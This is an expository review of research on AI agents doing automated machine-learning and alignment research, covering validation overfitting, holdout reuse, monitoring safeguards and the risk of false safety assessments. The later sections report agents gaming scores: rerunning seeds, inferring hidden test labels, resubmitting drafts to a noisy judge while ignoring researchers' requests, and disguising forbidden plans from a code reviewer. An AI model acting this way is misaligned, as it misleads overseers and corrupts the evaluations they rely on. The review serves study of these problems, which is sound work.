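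Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting: the agents had adapted to quirks of their validation data. Several of the same researchers later found a different explanation, described in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). The earlier agents wrote their own validation code and could split the data differently for every candidate, so a weak candidate could win because it was given an easy split. In some cases, a bug gave a candidate a perfect validation score on any data, and no later candidate could beat it.

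Scoring models on different test splits makes comparisons much noisier, because the errors the models share no longer cancel out. If two equally good models have an error correlation of 0.9, their scores will typically differ by about 0.9 points on the same 500 notes and by about 2.9 points on two different sets of 500 notes.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues made the measurement consistent. Before the search began, they divided the labeled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. A separate program scored every candidate, and the agents saw the search score but never the answers behind it. The table gives the average percentile, roughly the share of human entries that the agent beat, on 30 contests:

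| Evaluation during the search | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed splits, hidden answers, outside scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| The agents' own splits and scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The gains given in the paper's text are 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these figures imply. In both versions, two more days of work helped only the agents with consistent measurement.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues checked for overfitting by choosing the final submission on the same 10% that had guided the search. If the agents had been fitting quirks of those items, the submissions chosen this way should have got worse as the search went on. Test performance kept rising, and was almost as good as when the untouched 10% was used. The remaining gap to the submission with the best test score was about 4 percentile points. The researchers conclude that noise caused most of the earlier decline,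 but expect that true overfitting could still appear with more computing power. Because they changed the splits, the secrecy and the scoring program together, their comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

Brilliantov and colleagues tested several remedies separately, and their results are less encouraging. They had GLM 5.2 work on 29 contests in independent sessions of up to six hours, with 12 hours in total, and then picked the submission with the best validation score. In one variant, the prompt contained strict guidelines for validation. In another, an opening session built a simple baseline with a careful split, and later sessions started from its files. For the hidden split, the surrounding software set aside validation data and kept the answers from the agent. The results are again percentiles among human entries:

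| Setup | Chosen by validation score | Best by test score | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7 to 7.4) |
| Strict validation instructions | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| Shared baseline and split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) |
| Hidden validation split | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9) |

Strict instructions had a smaller gap than the hidden split, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. The shared baseline had the smallest gap mainly because its best submissions were worse. Its chosen submissions were no better than those of the independent sessions, so a small selection gap isn't a worthwhile goal by itself. Brilliantov and colleagues say they can't draw strong conclusions from these results.

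The weak effect of the hidden split seems to conflict with *AIRA2*, but the two studies used validation scores differently. The agents in *AIRA2* built each candidate on earlier winners, so one misleading score could misdirect days of work. The sessions in this experiment were independent, so a misleading score could affect only the final choice. The hidden split also left less data for training. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement, although neither study tested them.

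Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the gap depends more on how many different validation methods are in the pool than on how many submissions are. A 24-hour comparison on the same contests fits this idea. One continuous session, which can reuse its own validation code, had a gap of 1.9 points, while independent sessions had a gap of 6.8. In another test, on 14 contests, running three agents in parallel raised the score of the best available submission from 63.2 to 70.4, but the score of the submission chosen by validation rose only from 58.8 to 59.8. The extra attempts produced higher test scores, partly through luck, but selecting by validation score did not find them.

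### Limiting what a search learns from the test

Statisticians worked on repeated testing well before research agents existed. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, in which the analyst can access the test data, or holdout, only through a program. The program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with some random noise, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. The analyst can run many tests as long as few of them expose overfitting.

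*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses competition leaderboards, where entrants submit repeatedly. Organizers were already rounding scores and limiting how often entrants could submit, but they had little theory to guide them. The Ladder method shows an entrant a new, rounded score only if the submission beats that entrant's previous best by a fixed margin. Otherwise the old score stays up. This defeats the coin-flip trick, which depends on learning whether each set of guesses scored above or below 50%. Blum and Hardt report that their method withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle contest.

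The protection weakens when one entrant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, keeping the leaderboard's error within ε takes a number of test items proportional to

$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon^3}$$

where M is the number of accounts. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many items. A pipeline whose ten agents get separate feedback and pool what they learn is in much the same position as an entrant with ten accounts, and would need about ten times as many items for the same guarantee.

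### Why heavily reused benchmarks have held up

Years of reuse have damaged popular benchmarks less than the worst-case theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) review the evidence in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, models scored lower on them, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little substantial overfitting. One proposed explanation is that competing models tend to make similar predictions, which limits how much their scores can differ by luck.

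Bertran and colleagues offer another explanation, that successful strategies can be described briefly. A researcher may look at hundreds of validation scores, but the method they settle on is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a batch size. If a few words can convey everything the researcher learned from the validation data, the search could have produced only a limited number of models. A large validation set is unlikely to give a badly misleading score for any of them.

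The argument starts with one model that somebody chose before seeing the validation data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its error rate on n items is off by more than ε is at most

$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If there are N possible models, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all N models together with probability at least 1 − δ:

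$$|\hat{R} - R| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R̂ is the error rate on the validation set and R is the true error rate. For a prompt of at most B tokens from a vocabulary of size V, N is at most V to the power B + 1. Take a 32-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000, a validation set of 5,000 items and δ = 0.05:

$$\sqrt{\frac{33\ln(100{,}000) + \ln(40)}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.196$$

The validation score of a model built from that prompt could be wrong by almost 20 points, so this guarantee has little practical value. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense.

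They get a much tighter bound from a stricter version of the Ladder that answers each submission with one bit, telling the agent only whether the new model beat its best so far. Suppose an agent makes 50 submissions. The first always counts as an improvement, so by the seventh improvement the agent has learned only which of the other 49 submissions produced the other six. There are about 14 million possibilities, far fewer than there are prompts. The following table gives the largest error each bound allows, in percentage points:

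| What the search can pass on | Possible models | 500 items | 5,000 items | 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A choice among 100 fixed models | 100 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Seventh improvement with one-bit answers | 14 million | 14.9 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| A 32-token prompt | 10¹⁶⁵ | 61.9 | 19.6 | 6.2 |

The middle row divides δ equally among seven improvements, so that the guarantee covers all of them at once. This guarantee applies to the agent's own models, whereas the prompt bound covers only a model that someone rebuilds from the prompt.

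The experiments are stronger evidence for the explanation than the prompt bound is. On eight datasets, including census records, images and text, a Claude Opus agent tried to improve a model using its validation scores. Another instance condensed the resulting strategy into a short prompt. A fresh agent then received the prompt and the training data, but not the validation set or the original code. With 32-token prompts, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original's validation performance, or exceeded it, at 38 of 41 points where the original had improved. With an empty prompt, it only reached the level of the original's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information.

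On all eight datasets, agents given one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification datasets, a sharper version of the bound guaranteed that validation accuracy was within 0.6 to 2.5 points of true accuracy, and it differed from held-out accuracy by at most 1.9 points. One-bit feedback is an easy precaution for any pipeline that has to reuse a test set.

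Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their explanation fail. They gave agents the validation examples themselves, told them to maximize the validation score by any means, and for some tasks made the validation set smaller or its labels noisier. The agents often trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 points the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the 64 results without such a gap, so a failure to reproduce is a strong warning sign but doesn't prove overfitting.

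This test caught crude overfitting, but subtler kinds could pass it. For example, a prompt can include a lucky random seed, and a fresh agent that uses the same seed might reproduce the lucky score. Picking the best of 100 equally good seeds would inflate accuracy by about 5 points on 500 items, well within the 9.1 points that the bound allows. Short descriptions limit overfitting without removing it, and the limit is most useful with thousands of test items. The validation sets in these experiments had at least 5,000 items.

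The argument also assumes that the agent has no information about the validation data beyond what the experiment reveals. A model whose original training included the benchmark could get around both the short prompt and the one-bit answers. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the agents improved gradually and very short prompts lowered performance. They acknowledge that only datasets collected after the model's training would address the concern more directly.

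## Automated alignment research with a measurable score

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and an automated alignment researcher (AAR) is a research agent that works on it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many tasks in the field are hard to score. Three research programs in 2026 gave AARs a numerical score to raise. A score makes progress easy to see, but an agent that checks its score hundreds of times may find ways to raise it without making the progress the score is supposed to measure.

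### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small version of that problem, with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels training examples with many mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from the labels without copying the mistakes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AARs look for better ways to train the strong model.

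They measured success by performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Each term is an accuracy on the same test. The student is the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy the same model reaches when trained on the true labels. If the teacher is right on 60% of test items and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right on 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is as accurate as its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is less accurate.

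Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. In this example, one point of accuracy equals 0.05 of PGR. On a test of 1,000 items, the student's accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, or 0.07 of PGR, so equally good methods could get noticeably different scores.

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and a vague research direction, and they shared a forum and a store of code. The agents had no true labels for the training or test data. To learn how well a method worked, an agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which returned the PGR.

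The best method reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example, that means the student is right 79.4% of the time instead of 64.6%.

The comparison favors the agents in two ways. They could invent methods, while the two people tuned existing ones. They could also submit as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the test set "essentially" a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore somewhat inflated, because it is the best of many submissions. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. On 1,000 items, the best of 1,000 equally good models would score about 4.4 points above their true accuracy by chance. That is 0.22 of PGR in the example, whereas the agents gained 0.74.

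Some of the methods also look like real solutions to the problem. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the strong model's internal activity, without using labels, for a pattern that separates better responses from worse ones. It gives more weight to the teacher's labels where they agree with this pattern. It then adjusts the student to give the same verdict when the two responses swap places, and averages 16 trained copies so that a single lucky copy matters less.

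Wen and colleagues tracked the complexity of the methods, since accumulating small tricks can be a sign of overfitting. Complexity rose early and then leveled off while PGR kept rising. This is only mildly reassuring, because a lucky random seed raises the score without making the code more complicated.

### Raising PGR without the teacher

The researchers also built a mathematics task and a coding task, in which the student judges whether a proposed answer or program is correct. The agents found ways to score well on both that did not involve learning from a weak teacher.

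In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it chose that answer. In coding, agents grouped the programs by the model that seemed to have written them, then worked out which groups were more often correct. Wen and colleagues had collected programs from several models so that one model's style would not distort the task, but this let the agents exploit differences between the models. Agents also wrote tests and ran the programs to see whether they worked, but the experiment is meant to represent tasks that the supervisor cannot check so easily.

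An out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source than the training data, often exposes shortcuts like these, but here the shortcuts still worked. The mathematics training problems came from one collection and the test problems from the AIME competition, while the coding test used harder problems from the same collection as its training problems. The shortcuts probably survived because the candidate answers were produced in the same way for the new problems. If several attempts at a problem tend to agree on the right answer, they will probably do so in a new competition too.

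Because of these shortcuts, the researchers ran the main search on the chat task, which they considered harder to hack. That makes the 0.97 more credible, but only if the chat data contain no shortcut that everyone missed. The researchers had not predicted the hacks they found, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

Agents could also exploit the scoring service. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the copy with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also compared the scores of related submissions to work out the true labels of a few test items. The test answers then influenced the submissions even though the agents' workspaces didn't contain them.

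Limiting the number of submissions suppressed these hacks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any limit loose enough for practical research, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. A cap reduces the number of scores an agent sees but doesn't make each score less informative. The one-bit feedback that Bertran and colleagues studied limits how much each submission reveals and might work better here, though Wen and colleagues do not report trying it. Neither remedy does much to prevent a shortcut such as choosing the most common answer, since an agent may need only one or two submissions to confirm that it works.

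*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. It doesn't say how many there were or how many they might have missed.

### Transfer to new data and to Claude Sonnet 4

Testing a finished method on new tasks gives a more independent score than the search itself. Wen and colleagues took two methods that agents had developed on the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding, without adding or removing any components:

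| Method | Chat task, during the search | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not given separately | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The best method scored 0.47 on coding, about half its chat score of 0.97 but still double the human baseline. The second method relies on what the strong model can predict before any training, and those predictions were much weaker on code. These are good results for methods that the search could not have fitted to quirks of the new tasks. They may still be a little high, because the researchers allowed themselves to tune each method's settings on the new data. The best method's drop from chat to coding doesn't measure how inflated its chat score was, since coding may just be harder for it.

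The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method improved accuracy on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The tested method estimates how often the teacher's labels are wrong in different circumstances and corrects them using the strong model's own preferences. Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they drew out these preferences poorly, because they only asked the model to choose A or B in a single token.

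One unsuccessful transfer shows that a method can do well on the small models used for the search and add nothing measurable to a large one, even when no agent has cheated. It doesn't show that the 0.97 method would fail in production, where nobody has reported trying it.

### Ten failures and separate benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger project with much stricter safeguards. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied corrections for LLM judges.) The project's AARs ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the target model and used its score to plan the next attempt.

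The score for one benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that the training closes:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score on benchmark b. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so an agent gains little by concentrating on the easiest one.

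Each failure also had a held-out benchmark. The agents' instructions listed the benchmarks to optimize but did not include any test items or identify the held-out benchmark. The operating system blocked the agents from reading the held-out data, which belonged to a separate user account. The agents submitted trained models and received overall scores. In the weak-to-strong study they had submitted individual predictions, which made it much easier to learn about individual labels.

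Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper that described the method, the reasons it might work, the data and the settings, but no results. The system locked this text and later published it with the score, so the agent could not adjust its explanation to fit the outcome. A copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, trained on text from the agent or another leading model, or had a larger model generate data. Another monitor checked that the paper matched the code. The evaluator scored only the exact code that had been approved.

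### What the methods achieved

An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best score for each failure:

| Failure | Behavior to correct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Saying things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
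| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
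| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Most of these results are the best of 150 or more attempts, so they are somewhat too high, as Chen and colleagues note. The benchmarks average about 200 test items each. A score near 50% on 200 items has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is 7% of the gap to a perfect score. Random variation of that size can change which of two similar methods ranks higher, but it can't produce most of the gains in the table.

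The held-out benchmarks provide better evidence because they played no part in ranking the methods. For all ten failures, the method that ranked first on the optimized benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. Two of the held-out benchmarks are less separate from the optimized ones than the others are. The agents optimized on some games from a power-seeking benchmark, and the held-out set uses other games from the same benchmark. The held-out set for privacy uses a different section of another benchmark that the agents optimized.

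Chen and colleagues used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They point out that this made the held-out benchmark a validation set, so they used Petri as the final test. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks with the model under test to draw out bad behavior, and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

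Petri also suggests that much of the later climbing achieved little. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower scores are safer:

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

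A middling method was about as safe as the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that such small models can't get much safer with so little training, or that safety keeps improving too slowly for the test to detect. The winner could also have been selected partly by luck.

The safeguards did not prevent agents from fitting a benchmark through its scores, although Chen and colleagues say that an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" because it never sees the test examples. In one of their own experiments, a team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimized a different benchmark,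 and none of the winning methods improved the average score on unseen benchmarks by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using several benchmarks at once appears to be an important reason the main results held up elsewhere.

Even an accurate score can reward the wrong behavior, because the easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents tried to fix ten problems together. An additional check rejected the highest-scoring submission, which scored 48.02, because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed scored 21.61. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed this check.

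The main study tested whether its methods reduced a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following. The standard was loose, because a method failed only if a score dropped by more than the margins of error could explain. Instruction following got worse for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and none of these drops counted as a failure. A decline in all ten is hard to attribute to chance, although methods for the same target model share a baseline. The revised paper says the methods "largely" preserve ability. Anthropic's summary says they worked without degrading it, which is more than the instruction-following results support.

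Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 alignment researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the agents could revise their methods after each score and the alignment researchers could not.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent optimized for the Petri score in this experiment, so the 65%, unlike the main results, was not checked on a held-out test.

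### The 39 flagged methods

After the runs, a monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and looked for cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Chen and colleagues sort them as follows:

| Type of attempt | Number | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same model again in the hope of a luckier score | 26 | 67% |
| Creating training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 | 26% |
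| Disguising a forbidden plan from the reviewer | 8 | 21% |

The numbers add up to more than 39 because some attempts belong to more than one type. One agent, for example, planned to stress in its write-up that its data were generic and did not mirror a benchmark's categories, which counted as both copying a format and misleading the reviewer. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three of its ranking, and none became a reported method.

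These numbers are low, especially compared with BaitBench, where judges found reward hacking in more than half the runs. But they include only the cheating that the monitor detected. If the monitor caught half of it, the true rate would be about 4.9%. Chen and colleagues do not report a human check of the methods the monitor cleared. If people had read 100 of the cleared methods at random and found no cheating, they could have been fairly confident that the rate among all cleared methods was below 3%.

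Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning. Anthropic adds that future models may not. The argument applies only to deliberate cheating, since an agent that unknowingly trains on contaminated data has no plan to reveal.

### Claude models checking Claude's work

Training on a model's own outputs did not make these results circular. About 74% of the methods used text that the target model had written, and benchmarks from outside the pipeline then scored the trained model. The models that did the research and the models that checked it were more closely related:

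| Role | Model |
|---|---|
| Surveying earlier research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Proposing methods and writing the code | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Reviewing the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Scanning the records for cheating | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Confirming suspected cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Running the Petri conversations and judging them | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The code reviewer and the agent were the same model, so they may overlook the same problems. This could matter, for example, with public datasets, which 88% of the methods used. PostTrainBench showed that such a dataset can contain test problems that aren't visible in the code, and the reviewer may know no more about them than the agent does.

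The operating system also can't hide what a model learned in training. The held-out benchmarks draw on published work, and Opus 4.8's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. The agents weren't told which benchmark would be held out, which makes it harder to use such knowledge on purpose, but general familiarity with how researchers test for deception could still shape the methods.

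Petri's judge was also a Claude model, which raises the possibility of preference leakage. The ban on distillation rules out the main way this could happen, because the target models did not train on answers written by Claude. A slight influence could remain. For example, the best method for deception put a short fixed phrase of correction, chosen by the agent, before the target model's own answers. The public benchmarks reduce the concern further, since some use fixed rules instead of a judge. People would still have to rate a sample of the Petri conversations to establish whether the judge scored the trained and untrained models fairly.

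### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The two projects connected with Anthropic produced papers about methods. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes what the agents did during the runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents submitted findings, a hidden test scored them, and a public leaderboard ranked them. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

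To follow this much work, the researchers used check-ins. They copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. The original agent continued without seeing these questions. A judge model then rated from 0 to 100 how closely the agent's goal and behavior matched what the researchers wanted.

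One run tried to teach a model groups of invented concepts without making it less coherent. Scores improved steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task best, thought that the agents had stayed focused. The agents' check-ins revealed problems that this researcher had missed. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a rival. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimizing directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical versions in a row. It explained that the final ranking used each agent's maximum score, and said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. The researchers judged that these episodes did not spoil the run as a whole.

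In another run, the agents had to train a model to have a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input, that would survive further training. The test was too easy, and the agents reached the top score almost at once. They then built harder tests and used them to develop a method that worked. The researchers call this by far their most successful run, and when they repeated it, the agents behaved in much the same way. The researchers think the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise their score.

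This success needs explaining, because a test loses an important source of independence when the agent being tested writes it. The harder tests were stronger attempts to remove the backdoor, and anyone can run them to check whether the backdoor survives. An agent could still have chosen attacks that its method happened to resist. The report calls the result correct but gives no details of how the researchers verified it. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as the run went on, which made verification difficult.

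The remaining run went badly. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and LLM judges scored the drafts. The same draft could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents soon discovered this, and all of them began resubmitting the same draft until it scored high. One wrote in its log, "The lottery giveth and taketh." The post had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

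The researchers tried to intervene by asking the agents to try new things, changing how the score was calculated, and supplying a better draft written by a person. Each time, the agents tested whether the change would raise their scores, found that it did not, and went back to resubmitting. The later requests conflicted with the original instruction to maximize the score, which the agents kept following. The researchers acknowledge that the task may have encouraged this behavior by fixing the conclusion in advance.

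The check-ins also corrected the researchers' impression of a repeat of the run, which they had dismissed entirely. One agent had restarted with a fresh context and begun collecting real data from an online forum. When it lost first place, it went back to trying to raise its score.

Check-ins take little effort and have found things that people missed in both directions, but nobody has measured how often they are wrong. An agent can lie, and asking it about competition hints at what the researchers suspect. The submissions are firmer evidence, since ten nearly identical entries in a row are suspicious whatever the agent says about them.

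### Why cheating was rare in one program and constant in another

Agents in all three programs took advantage of noise in the scores. They picked lucky seeds in the weak-to-strong study, reran the same model in the ten-failures study and resubmitted the same draft at Arcadia. This tactic requires no access to hidden data, so file permissions don't prevent it. It works because the leaderboard keeps the highest score. Averaging the scores of identical submissions would remove most of the reward, though agents could still evade this with trivial changes.

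The model alone does not explain how often this happened. Opus 4.8 did the research in the ten-failures study, where the monitor flagged 2.4% of methods, and also ran the repeat of Arcadia's blog-post task, where resubmission again became the dominant strategy. The tasks differed in many ways that could matter. Chen and colleagues reviewed all code in advance, started a fresh session for every attempt and used benchmarks on which an agent could raise its score through real work. In the blog-post task, Arcadia's agents had a very noisy judge and no obvious way to produce work that it would score highly. Arcadia's first run was an intermediate case, in which real work could raise the score but some agents exploited its noise anyway.

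None of these comparisons was a controlled experiment. Chen and colleagues did not run their project without the code reviewer or the fresh sessions, so we can't credit the low rate to any one safeguard. The programs also counted different things. The 2.4% is the share of methods with a confirmed attempt to cheat, Arcadia describes stretches of behavior, and Wen and colleagues give no rate.

The amount of cheating is also a poor guide to how inaccurate a score is. The method optimized on a single prompt-injection benchmark lost nearly all of its gain on other benchmarks, a loss that required no cheating. Separate tests mattered more for the accuracy of the reported results. Chen and colleagues had a benchmark that the agents had never optimized for, and Wen and colleagues had two tasks that the agents had not used to develop their methods.

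## Alignment research and safety evaluation without an independent score

The projects in the previous section gave agents a score to improve, and the organizers could check the winning methods on benchmarks not used in the search. Nobody has such a score for whether a new AI system is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that researchers who rely on AI agents could therefore become confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to mislead them.

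### How honest agents could produce a false assurance

The argument concerns a company that uses its current model, Agent N, to help align its next one, Agent N+1. Agents and people run experiments and combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimated probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2, and people do less of the work each time.

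Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that this plan could fail because of an unnoticed error in an assessment that everyone finds convincing. They set aside cases where Agent N sabotages the research or where nobody finds a way to align Agent N+1.

Alignment is hard to measure directly because researchers can't safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Instead, they measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests, signals inside the network, or the behavior of weaker models deliberately made misaligned. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the real system, and reasonable experts may disagree. Capabilities research has less of this problem because a coding model's score on a coding test is close to what its developers want to know.

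People also make some of these judgments badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, despite a lack of supporting evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected this mistake because experiments could contradict the theory without hurting anyone, but a company may discover that its safety assessment was too optimistic only after it has deployed a misaligned system.

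Agents that learn from human approval can inherit these errors, because training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being evaluated. Agents produce more work than people can read closely, and their arguments may eventually use concepts that people can't follow. So far, people have devised the important metrics, including the PGR measure from the weak-to-strong study. If agents start to devise metrics too, a flaw in one will affect all the research that optimizes for it.

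The paper's evidence about current models supports only part of this. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce bad work, but they count cases that somebody caught, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their claim that reviewers will miss more of these errors in future is a prediction.

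The last step is combining the evidence, which can go wrong even if every individual paper is right about its own experiment. They imagine ten papers that each suggest Agent N+1 is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before any research, and a reassuring result is half as likely if the model is scheming. If the ten results are independent, the chance falls to

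$$\frac{0.2 \times 2^{-10}}{0.2 \times 2^{-10} + 0.8} \approx 0.02\%$$

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming model would produce reassuring results as easily as an honest one. The factor of 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001, becomes 0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the chance of scheming is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.101}{0.2 \times 0.101 + 0.8} \approx 2.5\%$$

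This is about 100 times as high. An eleventh paper that relied on the same theory would barely change it.

### What ten reviewers can miss

Shared errors weaken review in the same way. Suppose ten AI reviewers check a body of research, and each misses 20% of the errors in it. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given error is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if no model in the family can detect 10% of the errors, at least that share will remain however many reviewers the company adds.

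There is also a middle case, in which errors range smoothly from obvious to nearly invisible and no error is completely hidden. In one simple version, the share of errors that survives n reviewers is 1 / (1 + 4n). A single reviewer misses 20% in all three cases:

| Reviewers | Unrelated misses | Smooth range of difficulty | 10% of errors invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
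| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
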